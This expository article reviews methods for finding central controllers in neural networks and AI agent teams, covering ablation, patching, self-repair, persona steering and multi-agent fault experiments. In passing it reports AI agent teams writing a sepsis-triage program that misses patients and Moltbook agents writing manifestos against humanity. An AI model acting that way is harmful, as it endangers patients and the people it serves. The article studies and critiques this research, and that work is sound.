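$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}(A - 10), \qquad \text{output} = (A - 10) + B$$

A positive output means "true" and a negative one means "false". The experimenter gives the network a true statement and then changes A.

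| Change to A | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −1 | +1 |
| Set it to zero | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Set it to its average | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Use its value from a random statement | 12 or 8 | −1 or +1 | +1 or −1 |
| Use its value from a false statement | 8 | +1 | −1 |

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. Here it produces a "false" five times as strong as any the network normally gives. A network that had only lost its information about the statement should give no verdict. *Average ablation* produces no verdict because it replaces the activation with its average across inputs, which removes what A carries about this statement and keeps what A carries about statements in general. *Resample ablation* uses the activation from a randomly chosen input. Half the time that input is another true statement and nothing changes, so the experimenter has to average over many runs.

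In *patching*, the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. Copying A's value from a false statement flips the verdict, which shows that A carries information about truth and does not just keep the network running. The hamster transplants worked the same way.

Patching can also trace the path by which A acts. A affects the output both directly and through B, so the experimenter can send the value 8 along one path and leave 12 on the other. If only the direct path gets the 8, the output is −2 − 1 = −3, a change of −4. If only B gets it, the output is 2 + 1 = 3, a change of +2. These add up to the total change of −2. In larger networks, the effects of separate paths often don't add up to the total effect.

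Opposing paths through a network can cancel out. Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and found a neuron that was highly active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the answer "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to that answer. Many were strong, but the positive and negative ones roughly cancelled out. An experimenter who removed the neuron might conclude that it did nothing, even if cutting only some of its paths would change the output a great deal.

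### Activations that never occur naturally

In the example, A is always 8 or 12. Suppose the network also has a component that switches on only when A falls below 5. That component stays off in normal operation, but zeroing A would activate it, and the experimenter would attribute its effects to the loss of A.

Mixing values from different real inputs can cause the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In it, two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and natural points always lie within 1 unit of the centre. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ units from the centre. The same thing happens when the natural points fill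 almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. The researchers also tested three popular intervention methods on real networks, and all three produced activations outside the natural range.

Ablation can create an unnatural activation, which is harmless if the later layers respond as they would to a natural one. It is most misleading when it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the behaviour the experimenter expected, because the result then seems to confirm the hypothesis.

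Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. They pair each statement with a partner of the opposite kind and calculate the dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value the experimenter sets, $m$ is the midpoint of the activations for the two statements, and $\Delta$ is the partner statement's activation minus the original's. In the example, $m$ is 10 and $\Delta$ is 8 − 12 = −4. Leaving A alone gives a dose of +1, average ablation gives 0, patching in the false statement's value gives −1, and zeroing gives −5.

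With the standard methods, the dose depends on the pair of statements, and the experimenter does not choose it. Even average ablation can produce an extreme dose. If A were 12.1 for one statement and 11.9 for its partner, setting it to 10 would be a dose of −20. It is therefore safer to change an activation gradually within its natural range, and to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

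### When later layers make up for a loss

Removing a component can also have surprisingly little effect. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads did much of the copying of "Mary" to the output, but when the researchers disabled them, other heads did more of the copying. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called this self-repair "the Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda (2024) found several causes of self-repair and concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

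Self-repair also occurs outside language models, but it does not always work. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined networks that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped a layer, predictions often got worse at once and then recovered over the following layers. But in one network, TabPFN(2.5), the damage from removing an early layer usually lasted.

#### Backups or counterweights?

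In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues re-examined the three heads in GPT-2 small. The intact model favoured the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 13 to 1. Removing the three heads lowered this only to 2.29, or about 10 to 1, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues removed each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. They ranked the heads by how much more their removal mattered when the main heads were missing. A known backup ranked above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did about as much damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups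 were specific to those three heads.

They also tested whether the top eight heads on their list did the repairing. After removing the three main heads, they held these eight at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. The model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with about 0.27 for eight random heads. The ranking predicted repair much less well in 12 tests on other prompts and mechanisms, where its average correlation with measured repair was only about 0.12.

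Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, and the tiny network above shows why. Average ablation of A removes 2 units of direct support for "true", but the output falls by only 1 because B goes from −1 to 0. B follows the same rule throughout, even though it appears to compensate for the loss of A. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like B a counterweight.

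Researchers looked for counterweights in four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, using true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons by measured doses and recorded the contributions of 81 later components. Of these, 68 changed roughly linearly with the dose, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects of doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. If the components had responded only to a failure, their contributions should have stayed level and then jumped.

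In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. Some of Gong and colleagues' results fit this account, since the backups were already contributing before the removal and contributed more as more of the main heads were removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every word or piece of a word, even when nothing has been removed. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of judgement and chose components linked to words about truth and falsehood. The straight line also broke down for doses beyond −1. They have shown that much apparent repair can be ordinary operation, but true backups may still exist elsewhere.

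When looking for a controller, it matters whether a component is a standby controller, which takes over after a failure, or a counterweight, which is always acting and need not detect anything. Either can make another, important component look dispensable. The one or two neurons in each model have a large influence, but over a single kind of verdict, so they may be only part of one habit.

### What mechanistic evidence adds

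A successful ablation shows that a behaviour needs a component. *Mechanistic evidence* shows how information in one part comes to determine what other parts do. It also shows what the component represents, which other parts use it, and whether changing it redirects behaviour coherently.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend studying networks at the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain: what a system computes, how it represents information, and what it is made of. A cash register, for example, adds numbers. It may represent them in decimal or binary, and it may be made of gears or silicon. Removing a gear can show that addition needs the gear, but not whether the register uses decimal or binary numbers.

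Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, shows how much ablation results depend on the network's wiring. The experiments drew on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Simulated agents in a small grid (Phua states that they were not conscious) saw two cues and had to report each one later. Their workspace had four memory slots, and Phua removed slots after training.

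| Slots left | Both reports correct |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0.0% |

The last row is weak evidence about what the agents had learned, because Phua designed them so that the cues could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. The middle row is more informative but harder to interpret. Two slots might seem enough for two cues, so some of the loss may come from the agents never having trained with a half-empty workspace.

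Phua also built agents with a "self-model", a module that monitors the workspace and produces a confidence rating. Removing it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2% instead of 88.5%, but confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Again, the wiring made this clean separation of two abilities likely, since confidence depended entirely on the self-model and actions bypassed it.

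A third result was less predictable. Random noise in the workspace, at only 4% of the normal variation in its signals, cut the accuracy of the agents without a self-model from 100% to 75%. Agents trained with a self-model withstood far more noise, even when Phua switched the self-model off. The ablation suggests that something else about their design or training protected them, whereas comparing the two designs alone would have suggested that the self-model did.

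#### Swapping a message

Even when many parts need a workspace, it may only pass answers along, as the telephone operator in the taxi office does with calls. He and Wu (2026) devised a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* They trained a small language model with separate modules that could communicate only through a workspace. One module had records of who held each object, and another of where each person was. The model needed both to answer "Where is the football?"

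In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ran the model on the first input but replaced the first module's message with its message from the second. There are three possible answers:

- "Room" would mean that the message had no effect.
- "Kitchen" would mean that the message already contained the final answer, and the second module passed it on.
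- "Hospital" would mean that the message identified Bill, and the second module looked him up in its own records.

Across 2,048 such cases, the model gave the "hospital" kind of answer 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the researchers left the message unchanged. If Bill had been in the hospital in both inputs, the last two explanations would have predicted the same answer, which is a weakness of many ordinary patching experiments.

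He and Wu then trained two models with the same design on different data. Both answered nearly every question correctly, and both failed when the researchers switched off the workspace, so ablation could not distinguish them. But after the swap, one gave the "kitchen" kind of answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the "hospital" kind in all 512.

The researchers also tested how the message affected the second module, which forms a query that determines which of its records it looks up. Restoring the old query while keeping the new message brought back the original answer in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. When they kept the old message and inserted only the new query, the answer matched that of the full swap, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore acted by changing which record the module looked up.

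Zero ablation can also miss a route that is in use. Two models with a second route between the modules lost only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers when the workspace was switched off. But swapping a message in the workspace produced 76 and 134 answers of the "hospital" kind, compared with 3 and 2 after adding random noise.

The main models had only 6.9 million parameters, and their design made every route easy to trace. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, a similar swap raised the number of such answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, a clear but much less complete effect. No module in He and Wu's models qualified as a central controller. One module supplied a name, another looked it up, and a rule the researchers had built in decided which module would answer.

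### Plans in a game-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked all three questions about a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so planning ahead helps, but the network had no built-in planner.

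The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to find out what those activations represented. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their predictions often formed connected routes, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

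A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations that seemed to encode the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. They shifted the activations for squares on the short route towards "never", and those for the start of the long route towards the direction that led along it. If the network used these activations as its plan, the player should take the long route, which it would not normally do.

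| Layer changed | Player took the long route | With random changes | Box took the long route | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box results for layer 3 are the strongest evidence, because random changes there almost never worked. Elsewhere, success varied widely from one random change to another. The player still solved the level by the other route, so the interventions did more than disrupt play. A few changes redirected a whole series of moves coherently, as changing a plan should.

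The network stores the plan for each square at the matching position in its layers, so the plan is spread out rather than held in one place. It extends routes from several boxes and targets at the same time. At each step, its main connections combine information from a position and its immediate neighbours, much as a bird in a flock responds to those nearby. The network may therefore produce one coherent plan largely through local rules, although networks of this type usually also share a summary of the whole board.

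### Does one representation set a model's character?

Language models can play many characters but usually answer as a helpful assistant. If one internal representation kept them in that role whatever the task, it would be a good candidate for a central controller.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer the same questions both as the default assistant and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a whale. They averaged each model's activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all 275 roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In all three models, it resembled the direction along which the roles differed most.

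The researchers then pushed the activations along this axis while the models answered. A small push away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity completely, and a larger one often made them sound mystical or theatrical. Models also drifted along the axis without being pushed, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on how they worked. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable.

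One direction therefore influences how a model presents itself across many roles, which is some evidence for a shared state. But a model's position along that direction does not fully describe its character, since accounting for 70% of the variation between roles took 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model. The stable capabilities also suggest that much of what a model does depends little on that position.

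Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, in more detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into thousands of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style. The model answered as itself, played four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and wrote stories. They filtered out features that were rare, generic or tied to particular wording, then compared the remaining features.

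| Layer | Features shared by assistant and roles | Features shared by assistant and stories |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 |

The roles thus seem to build on the assistant, while characters in stories mostly do not. At layer 9, Danilov and colleagues found four features that could each bring the assistant back in place of a role or a story. Other features only gave the role some of the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help. The researchers describe the organisation as distributed. However, they intervened at twice the highest activation they had recorded for each feature, so some of the effects may not occur in normal use.

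A model's character can also change with little effect on what the model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes to measure how models represented the truth of statements while they played historical figures. Prompts, examples and light training produced convincing characters but hardly changed these representations. More intensive character training began to shift them, most clearly in the larger model. So, at least in ordinary role-play, whatever determines the character does not determine everything the model represents.

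A shared influence on many behaviours explains these results better than either a single controller or a collection of unrelated habits. A stricter test would change the representation proposed as the controller, keeping it within its natural range, and score the model on many unrelated tasks, from giving advice to writing code. It would also hold the representation fixed while giving the model new instructions about how to behave. If the representation is in control, those instructions should have little effect on any of the tasks.

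## Testing a team of AI agents

The agents in a team communicate in ordinary language, so their messages are much easier to interpret than the activations inside a model. An experimenter can read a message, delay it, or replace its sender with a short script. The orchestrator is usually the obvious candidate for central controller, but planning, assigning tasks, remembering and combining results are separate jobs, and a team may need an agent's judgement for only some of them.

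### Taking the orchestrator's work apart

Suppose an orchestrator and four workers have to plan a school trip from Leeds to Lisbon. The orchestrator divides the task into flights, hotels, activities and insurance, and gives each part to a worker. It tracks prices and dates as they come in, then chooses the final itinerary. The experimenter can remove each of the orchestrator's jobs or give it to a fixed script.

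| Job | Remove it | Give it to a script |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Send every worker the whole request | Use the same list of subtasks every time |
| Assigning | Let workers pick their own subtasks | Give the next subtask to the next free worker |
| Remembering | Clear the orchestrator's notes after each round | Save every result in a file that all can read |
| Combining | Return the workers' results as they are | Pick the cheapest options whose dates match |

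If the plans fail when nobody assigns subtasks, but a script that hands them out in turn works as well as the orchestrator, the team needs someone or something to assign subtasks but doesn't need the orchestrator's judgement. If the script does worse, the orchestrator was probably using information about the workers or the trip, though the script might also be a bad one. A good alternative is to replay the orchestrator's messages from an earlier run of the same task, since they are just as well written but don't depend on what the workers find this time.

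Changing one job at a time takes eight versions of the team, plus the original. Testing every combination would take $3^4 = 81$ versions, but a few combinations are worth testing because one job can compensate for a change in another. For example, workers who have seen the whole plan may not need anyone to assign the parts.

The next step is to swap the orchestrator with a worker, giving the worker the orchestrator's instructions, tools and records. If both run on the same model, the team will probably behave much as before, since copies of a model tend to act alike. This would suggest that any control comes from the position rather than the particular agent. The test is more informative if the promoted worker has a recognisable preference, such as travelling by train. If the team books trains when that worker is in charge, but not when an ordinary worker has the same preference, the position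 gives its holder control over the choice.

Removing an orchestrator can also stop a team for reasons unrelated to control. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, describe magelab, a program they wrote for running teams of agents. In magelab, an idle agent wakes only when a task or message arrives, and the run ends when no tasks or messages are waiting. If an experimenter deleted the orchestrator before it had assigned any work, the workers would never start, even if they could have divided up the task themselves. The table therefore has the experimenter send the request to every worker when removing the planner.

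Agents also behave differently from run to run, so each version of the team needs many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50%, the experimenter needs about 36 runs of each version. A fall from 80% to 70% takes many more:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1^2} \approx 290$$

A gentler option is to make agents unreliable instead of removing them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, gave every agent in a team the same probability $p$ of answering at random in each round of discussion, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They defined the team's resilience as

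$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

where $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at error rate $p$. In 30 randomly connected teams that answered questions about chess moves, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. But rewriting the agents' instructions also raised it, with the links unchanged, so resilience is not a measure of how a team is controlled. The shape of the curve matters too. A team whose accuracy falls steadily to zero has a resilience of 0.5, and so does one that works perfectly until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then collapses. To look for a controller, the experimenter could make one agent unreliable at a time and compare the curves.

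### Who chooses the route

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of assigning work, deciding which agent to ask. The agents form a network and can communicate only with their neighbours. Each software tool belongs to one agent, and its output depends on a secret key, so other agents can't guess the output. An entry agent receives a task, such as running two tools on a piece of text and merging the results. It has to get requests to the tools' owners, who may be several steps away, and then submit the answer.

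Cheng and colleagues define two ways to route a request. Under *entry-controlled routing*, the entry agent picks every step, and the agents along the way only supply local information and pass the request on. Under *recursive routing*, each agent that receives the request decides whether to answer, refuse or forward it. The links, tools and tasks are the same in both, unlike in the comparison of orchestrators with forums, so a difference in success would come from who makes the decisions. However, the published scores cover only recursive routing, so the work provides a design for this comparison but no result yet.

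Recursive routing is only partly leaderless. Routing is distributed among the agents, but the entry agent does much of the planning and combining of results. Only the entry agent sees the whole task at the start, and it also submits the answer.

The benchmark has a built-in promotion test, because every agent takes a turn as the entry agent for each task while the tools and links stay where they are. Some agents will do worse because they are farther from the tools. If one agent did much better than others at the same distance, the experimenter would have a reason to examine it more closely.

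In another test, Cheng and colleagues told the entry agent which agent owned each tool and gave it a shortest route to that agent. They then gave the same directions to every participating agent. If the agents' only problem was not knowing the way, telling all of them should have helped at least as much as telling only the entry agent.

| Model | Success when only the entry agent had directions | Success when every agent had them |
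|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 33.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.5% | 27.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 33.6% | 5.1% |

All three models did worse. The directions always started from the entry agent, which may have confused agents partway along the route. Whatever the cause, extra instructions alone can worsen performance. An experimenter who removes an agent's job by changing its instructions therefore needs a comparison in which the instructions change but the agent keeps its job.

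Cheng and colleagues' best method completed 53.7% of tasks, but only 22.5% when one agent deliberately sent requests to its least promising neighbour, and 3.2% when three did. Completion fell most when these agents were at hubs. Since no agent was in charge of routing, this drop is evidence that the agents depended on one another, not that the team had lost a controller.

### When messages go missing

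In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as using a shopping site and repairing software. In most runs, the researchers dropped, delayed or altered a message between parts of the system. Despite these faults, "flat" teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for "sequential" teams and 3.2% for "hierarchical" ones. This looks like strong evidence that teams cope better with faults when they have no leader.

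All three teams, including the flat one, have one agent that makes the final decision. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to the deciding agent. The flat team has the same chain plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the worker its task, checks the evidence and decides.

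Zhou and colleagues compared matching runs and found that nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults in the evidence handoff, the step where the worker sends its evidence.

| Message affected | Fault | Difference between flat and sequential teams, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Request for work | Lost | At most 0.5 |
| Result from a tool or website | Lost | At most 0.7 |
| Result from a tool or website | Altered | At most 0.3 |
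| Worker's evidence | Lost | 66.5 |
| Worker's evidence | Altered | 42.3 |

A second route for the evidence is no use if a fault has already stopped the worker from producing any. The overall scores make the advantage look more general than it is, because five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff. If messages had gone missing equally often at the three stages, the flat team's advantage would have been at most

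$$\frac{0.5 + 0.7 + 66.5}{3} \approx 23 \text{ points}$$

A smaller follow-up, with 18 runs of each version, tested the explanation directly. When the researchers corrupted only the first handoff, the flat team always succeeded and the sequential team always failed. Once the sequential team could detect bad evidence and fetch a new copy, it always succeeded too. When the fault affected every route the evidence could take, both teams always failed. Success depended on whether good evidence could still get through, and the sequential team could recover it without changing its chain of authority.

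The comparison between sequential and hierarchical teams comes closer to testing the effect of who decides, since only the hierarchical team has a supervisor. Their scores were almost identical, but we can infer little about that effect from them, because both teams had lost their only route for the evidence and no supervisor could have made up for that. A better experiment would also give the supervisor a second route for the evidence, then change who makes the decision.

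The scoring may also have widened the gap. For some tasks, a correct answer counted as a success only if it came with the expected evidence. In one run on a copy of Reddit, the team gave the right answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing.

The study is still useful to anyone planning to cut links. In 110 runs on site-administration tasks, a sequential or hierarchical team lost a result it had requested. The team got another result later in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. A link can therefore look unimportant because an agent can ask again. Faults can also be hard to spot. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning, rising to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. An experimenter who blocks part of a message should check what the receiver did with the rest, because the delivery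 log may look normal.

### Adding a part instead of removing one

Removing a part can show that a team needs it, but the experimenter has to add a part to find out whether the team lacks something.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know why. In one task, a manager and eight coders wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another.

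The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, which gives an average of at least

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1445$$

The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 1 and 5 points with the remaining two.

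In the next version, the manager had to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. In comparison versions, every coder was told either to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system or to report concerns to the manager. Neither instruction reliably closed the gap, so mentioning safety in the instructions was not enough. Having a lead worked well with three of the five models but unevenly with the other two. The most reliable version combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

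To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each gain remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

| Compared with the ordinary team | Gain in safety score | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
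|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

About three-quarters of the lead's effect was therefore associated with the three behaviours. The document seems to have worked differently, perhaps by making each coder more cautious about their own part.

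This is good evidence that naming a lead changed how the teams behaved, but weaker evidence that those changes in behaviour affected their scores. The researchers did not control whether a team tested its program, so something else may have caused both the testing and the better score. The model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

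Before the change, the ordinary team had a manager that decided who did what, but no agent had the job of checking the finished program. A team can have central control over assigning work but not over safety. A team's response to a new lead also does not prove that it now depends on that lead. To test that, the experimenter could remove the lead halfway through and introduce a new fault. The coders would still need a lead if they left the fault alone, but the lead's example might have been enough if they fixed it.

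### Switching off modules

Sometimes an effect that seems to emerge from interaction is already in the program. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, simulated small groups of agents that each assigned probabilities to ten categories. Liu measured how far the probabilities were from an even spread, averaged this over agents and time, and divided the result by the same average for isolated agents working with text:

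$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average distance from an even spread}}{\text{same average for isolated text agents}}$$

Liu interprets a score above 1 as a sign that the agents amplify one another's biases. Groups averaged 0.84 when they worked with text and 1.40 when they worked with images, so images seemed to make biases spread.

In the simulation, however, a single module treated images differently from text, by adding random noise and a shift to the agents' probabilities. Liu switched it off and ran everything again with the same random numbers, then repeated both versions with agents that could not communicate. The average scores for images were:

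| | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Agents are isolated | 1.52 | 0.99 |

The module raised the score by 0.53 whether or not the agents could communicate, so the apparent contagion did not depend on contact between them. If it had, switching off the module should have lowered the score much more in the top row.

Communication lowered the score by about 0.12 with the module on or off, and this drop may also be a result of the setup. In Liu's later runs with real language models, "communication" meant that software moved each agent's probabilities 30% of the way towards the group's average. If one agent is certain of option A and another of option B, this blending makes both less certain. It cannot increase the group's average distance from an even spread.

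That makes another of Liu's results harder to interpret. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents scored 1.02 for text and 1.72 for real images, which Liu takes as support for the simulation's prediction. But blending alone could not have raised the score. The pictures may have made each agent's answers more lopsided. Showing the same pictures to isolated agents would test this.

The same procedure works for any team with parts the experimenter can switch off, such as invented personalities, a shared memory or a list of suggested topics. The experimenter needs to test each part with and without communication between the agents.

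### Hidden operators and unplanned outages

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents read a file containing suggested topics before posting. One suggestion was to "share something you helped your human with today", and the phrase "my human" then spread across the site. In other posts that seemed more surprising, agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity.

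People could have been responsible for much of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts operating Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. An operator who runs 88 agents could be their central controller. Journalists also found that people could post directly as any agent.

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by its timing. The software that ran most agents woke them on a schedule, at least four hours apart, whereas a person could prompt one at any moment. Li therefore measured how regular each agent's posts were:

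$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

| Coefficient of variation (CoV) | Li's interpretation | Share of classifiable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The shares cover only the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in the two weeks Li studied, or about 18% of the total.

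#### Does irregular timing mean a person?

An agent that wakes on schedule does not have to post every time. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$, depending on what it finds. With no human involved, its coefficient of variation would be

$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on half of its visits would score 0.71, which counts as unclear under Li's method. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

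The site's shutdown could cause a regular agent to be classed as human-influenced. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. An agent might post exactly every four hours except for one 48-hour gap around the shutdown. If its record contains 20 normal gaps and this long one, the average gap is 6.1 hours and the standard deviation is about 9.4 hours, so its coefficient of variation is about 1.5. Li mentions excluding only gaps shorter than a second.

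The site's outage may help explain why agents looked more regular over shorter periods. From 7 to 10 February, after the site came back online, 39.3% of active agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. But the share was 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February, so the outage cannot fully explain the difference.

#### What the shutdown can show

Li's main evidence for the method comes from the restart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human influence came back first, as the method would predict.

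But the site had reset every agent's login, so an agent could return only after its owner noticed and reconnected it. An attentive owner might still let the agent choose its own posts. Li also says the opposite elsewhere, that agents on a schedule resumed first because nobody had to reconfigure them. The figure of 36.9% does not match Li's own overall figure of 54.8%, and using the overall figure would shrink the difference from 51 points to 33. Accounts that had posted before the shutdown, unlike those that joined afterwards, would also have a long gap in their records. If early returners were mostly older accounts, they would look irregular for that reason alone.

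The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li's methods section gives start and end times about 68 hours apart, on 31 January and 3 February. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. But the data include comments from 2 February, when the site should have been down on either account.

Other signs of human involvement did not support the timing classes, though Li had hoped they would. Advertising, phrases suggesting an assigned task and exaggerated talk about being an AI were no more common in one class than another (p = 0.20), nor were particular kinds of owner. Li takes this to mean that timing and content reflect different aspects of human influence. It could equally mean that one or both do not measure human influence at all. Deciding between these explanations would require posts whose true origin is known, and Li acknowledges having no such set.

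The most widely reported finding was that none of six viral topics started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li could classify the timing of only four of the agents that started them. If these had been random picks from the classifiable agents, the chance that none would count as autonomous is

$$(1 - 0.153)^4 \approx 0.51$$

so the result is about as surprising as a coin landing heads. Li adds that the topics faded after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. But "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own suggestions, became 3.9 times less common, a bigger drop than for consciousness, the crustacean religion or cryptocurrency, all of which Li attributes to people. Since the whole site went down at once, there was no comparison group to show how quickly such topics fade anyway.

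People may well have written or prompted the famous posts, and the security findings show that they easily could have. The timing data add little evidence that they did.

#### Four accounts and one day

Li's evidence of coordination is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.1% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one operator ran all four.

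A twelve-second gap between the accounts' comments is too short to be chance, but four separate programs watching the same list of new posts would also comment close together. Li found that comments were no more alike between accounts than within them, and more varied than those of typical users. Li concedes that this does not favour a single operator. The order of the comments could help distinguish the two explanations, because a script that worked through its accounts one by one would tend to post in the same order each time, while the order would often change with separate programs.

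The four accounts' share then fell to 0.5%, which Li's summary links to action by the site. But Li's sampling changed at the same time. Li collected all comments up to 5 February, but afterwards mainly those on posts that already had at least 20 comments. The four accounts had mostly targeted new posts with few votes, so the later sample may have missed some of their activity. They probably did slow down sharply, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

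#### Preparing for the next outage

Researchers cannot schedule an accident, but they can work out in advance which accidents would be informative. Moltbook's shutdown stopped agents and owners together, and other failures would stop only one of them:

| What fails | If agents choose their own posts | If people direct them |
|---|---|---|
| Owners cannot reach their agents, but the agents keep running | Posting continues as usual | Posts stop or lose their direction |
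| The model stops working, but people can still post by hand | Posts stop | Some posts continue |
| One operator's computer fails | Only that operator's agents stop | The same |

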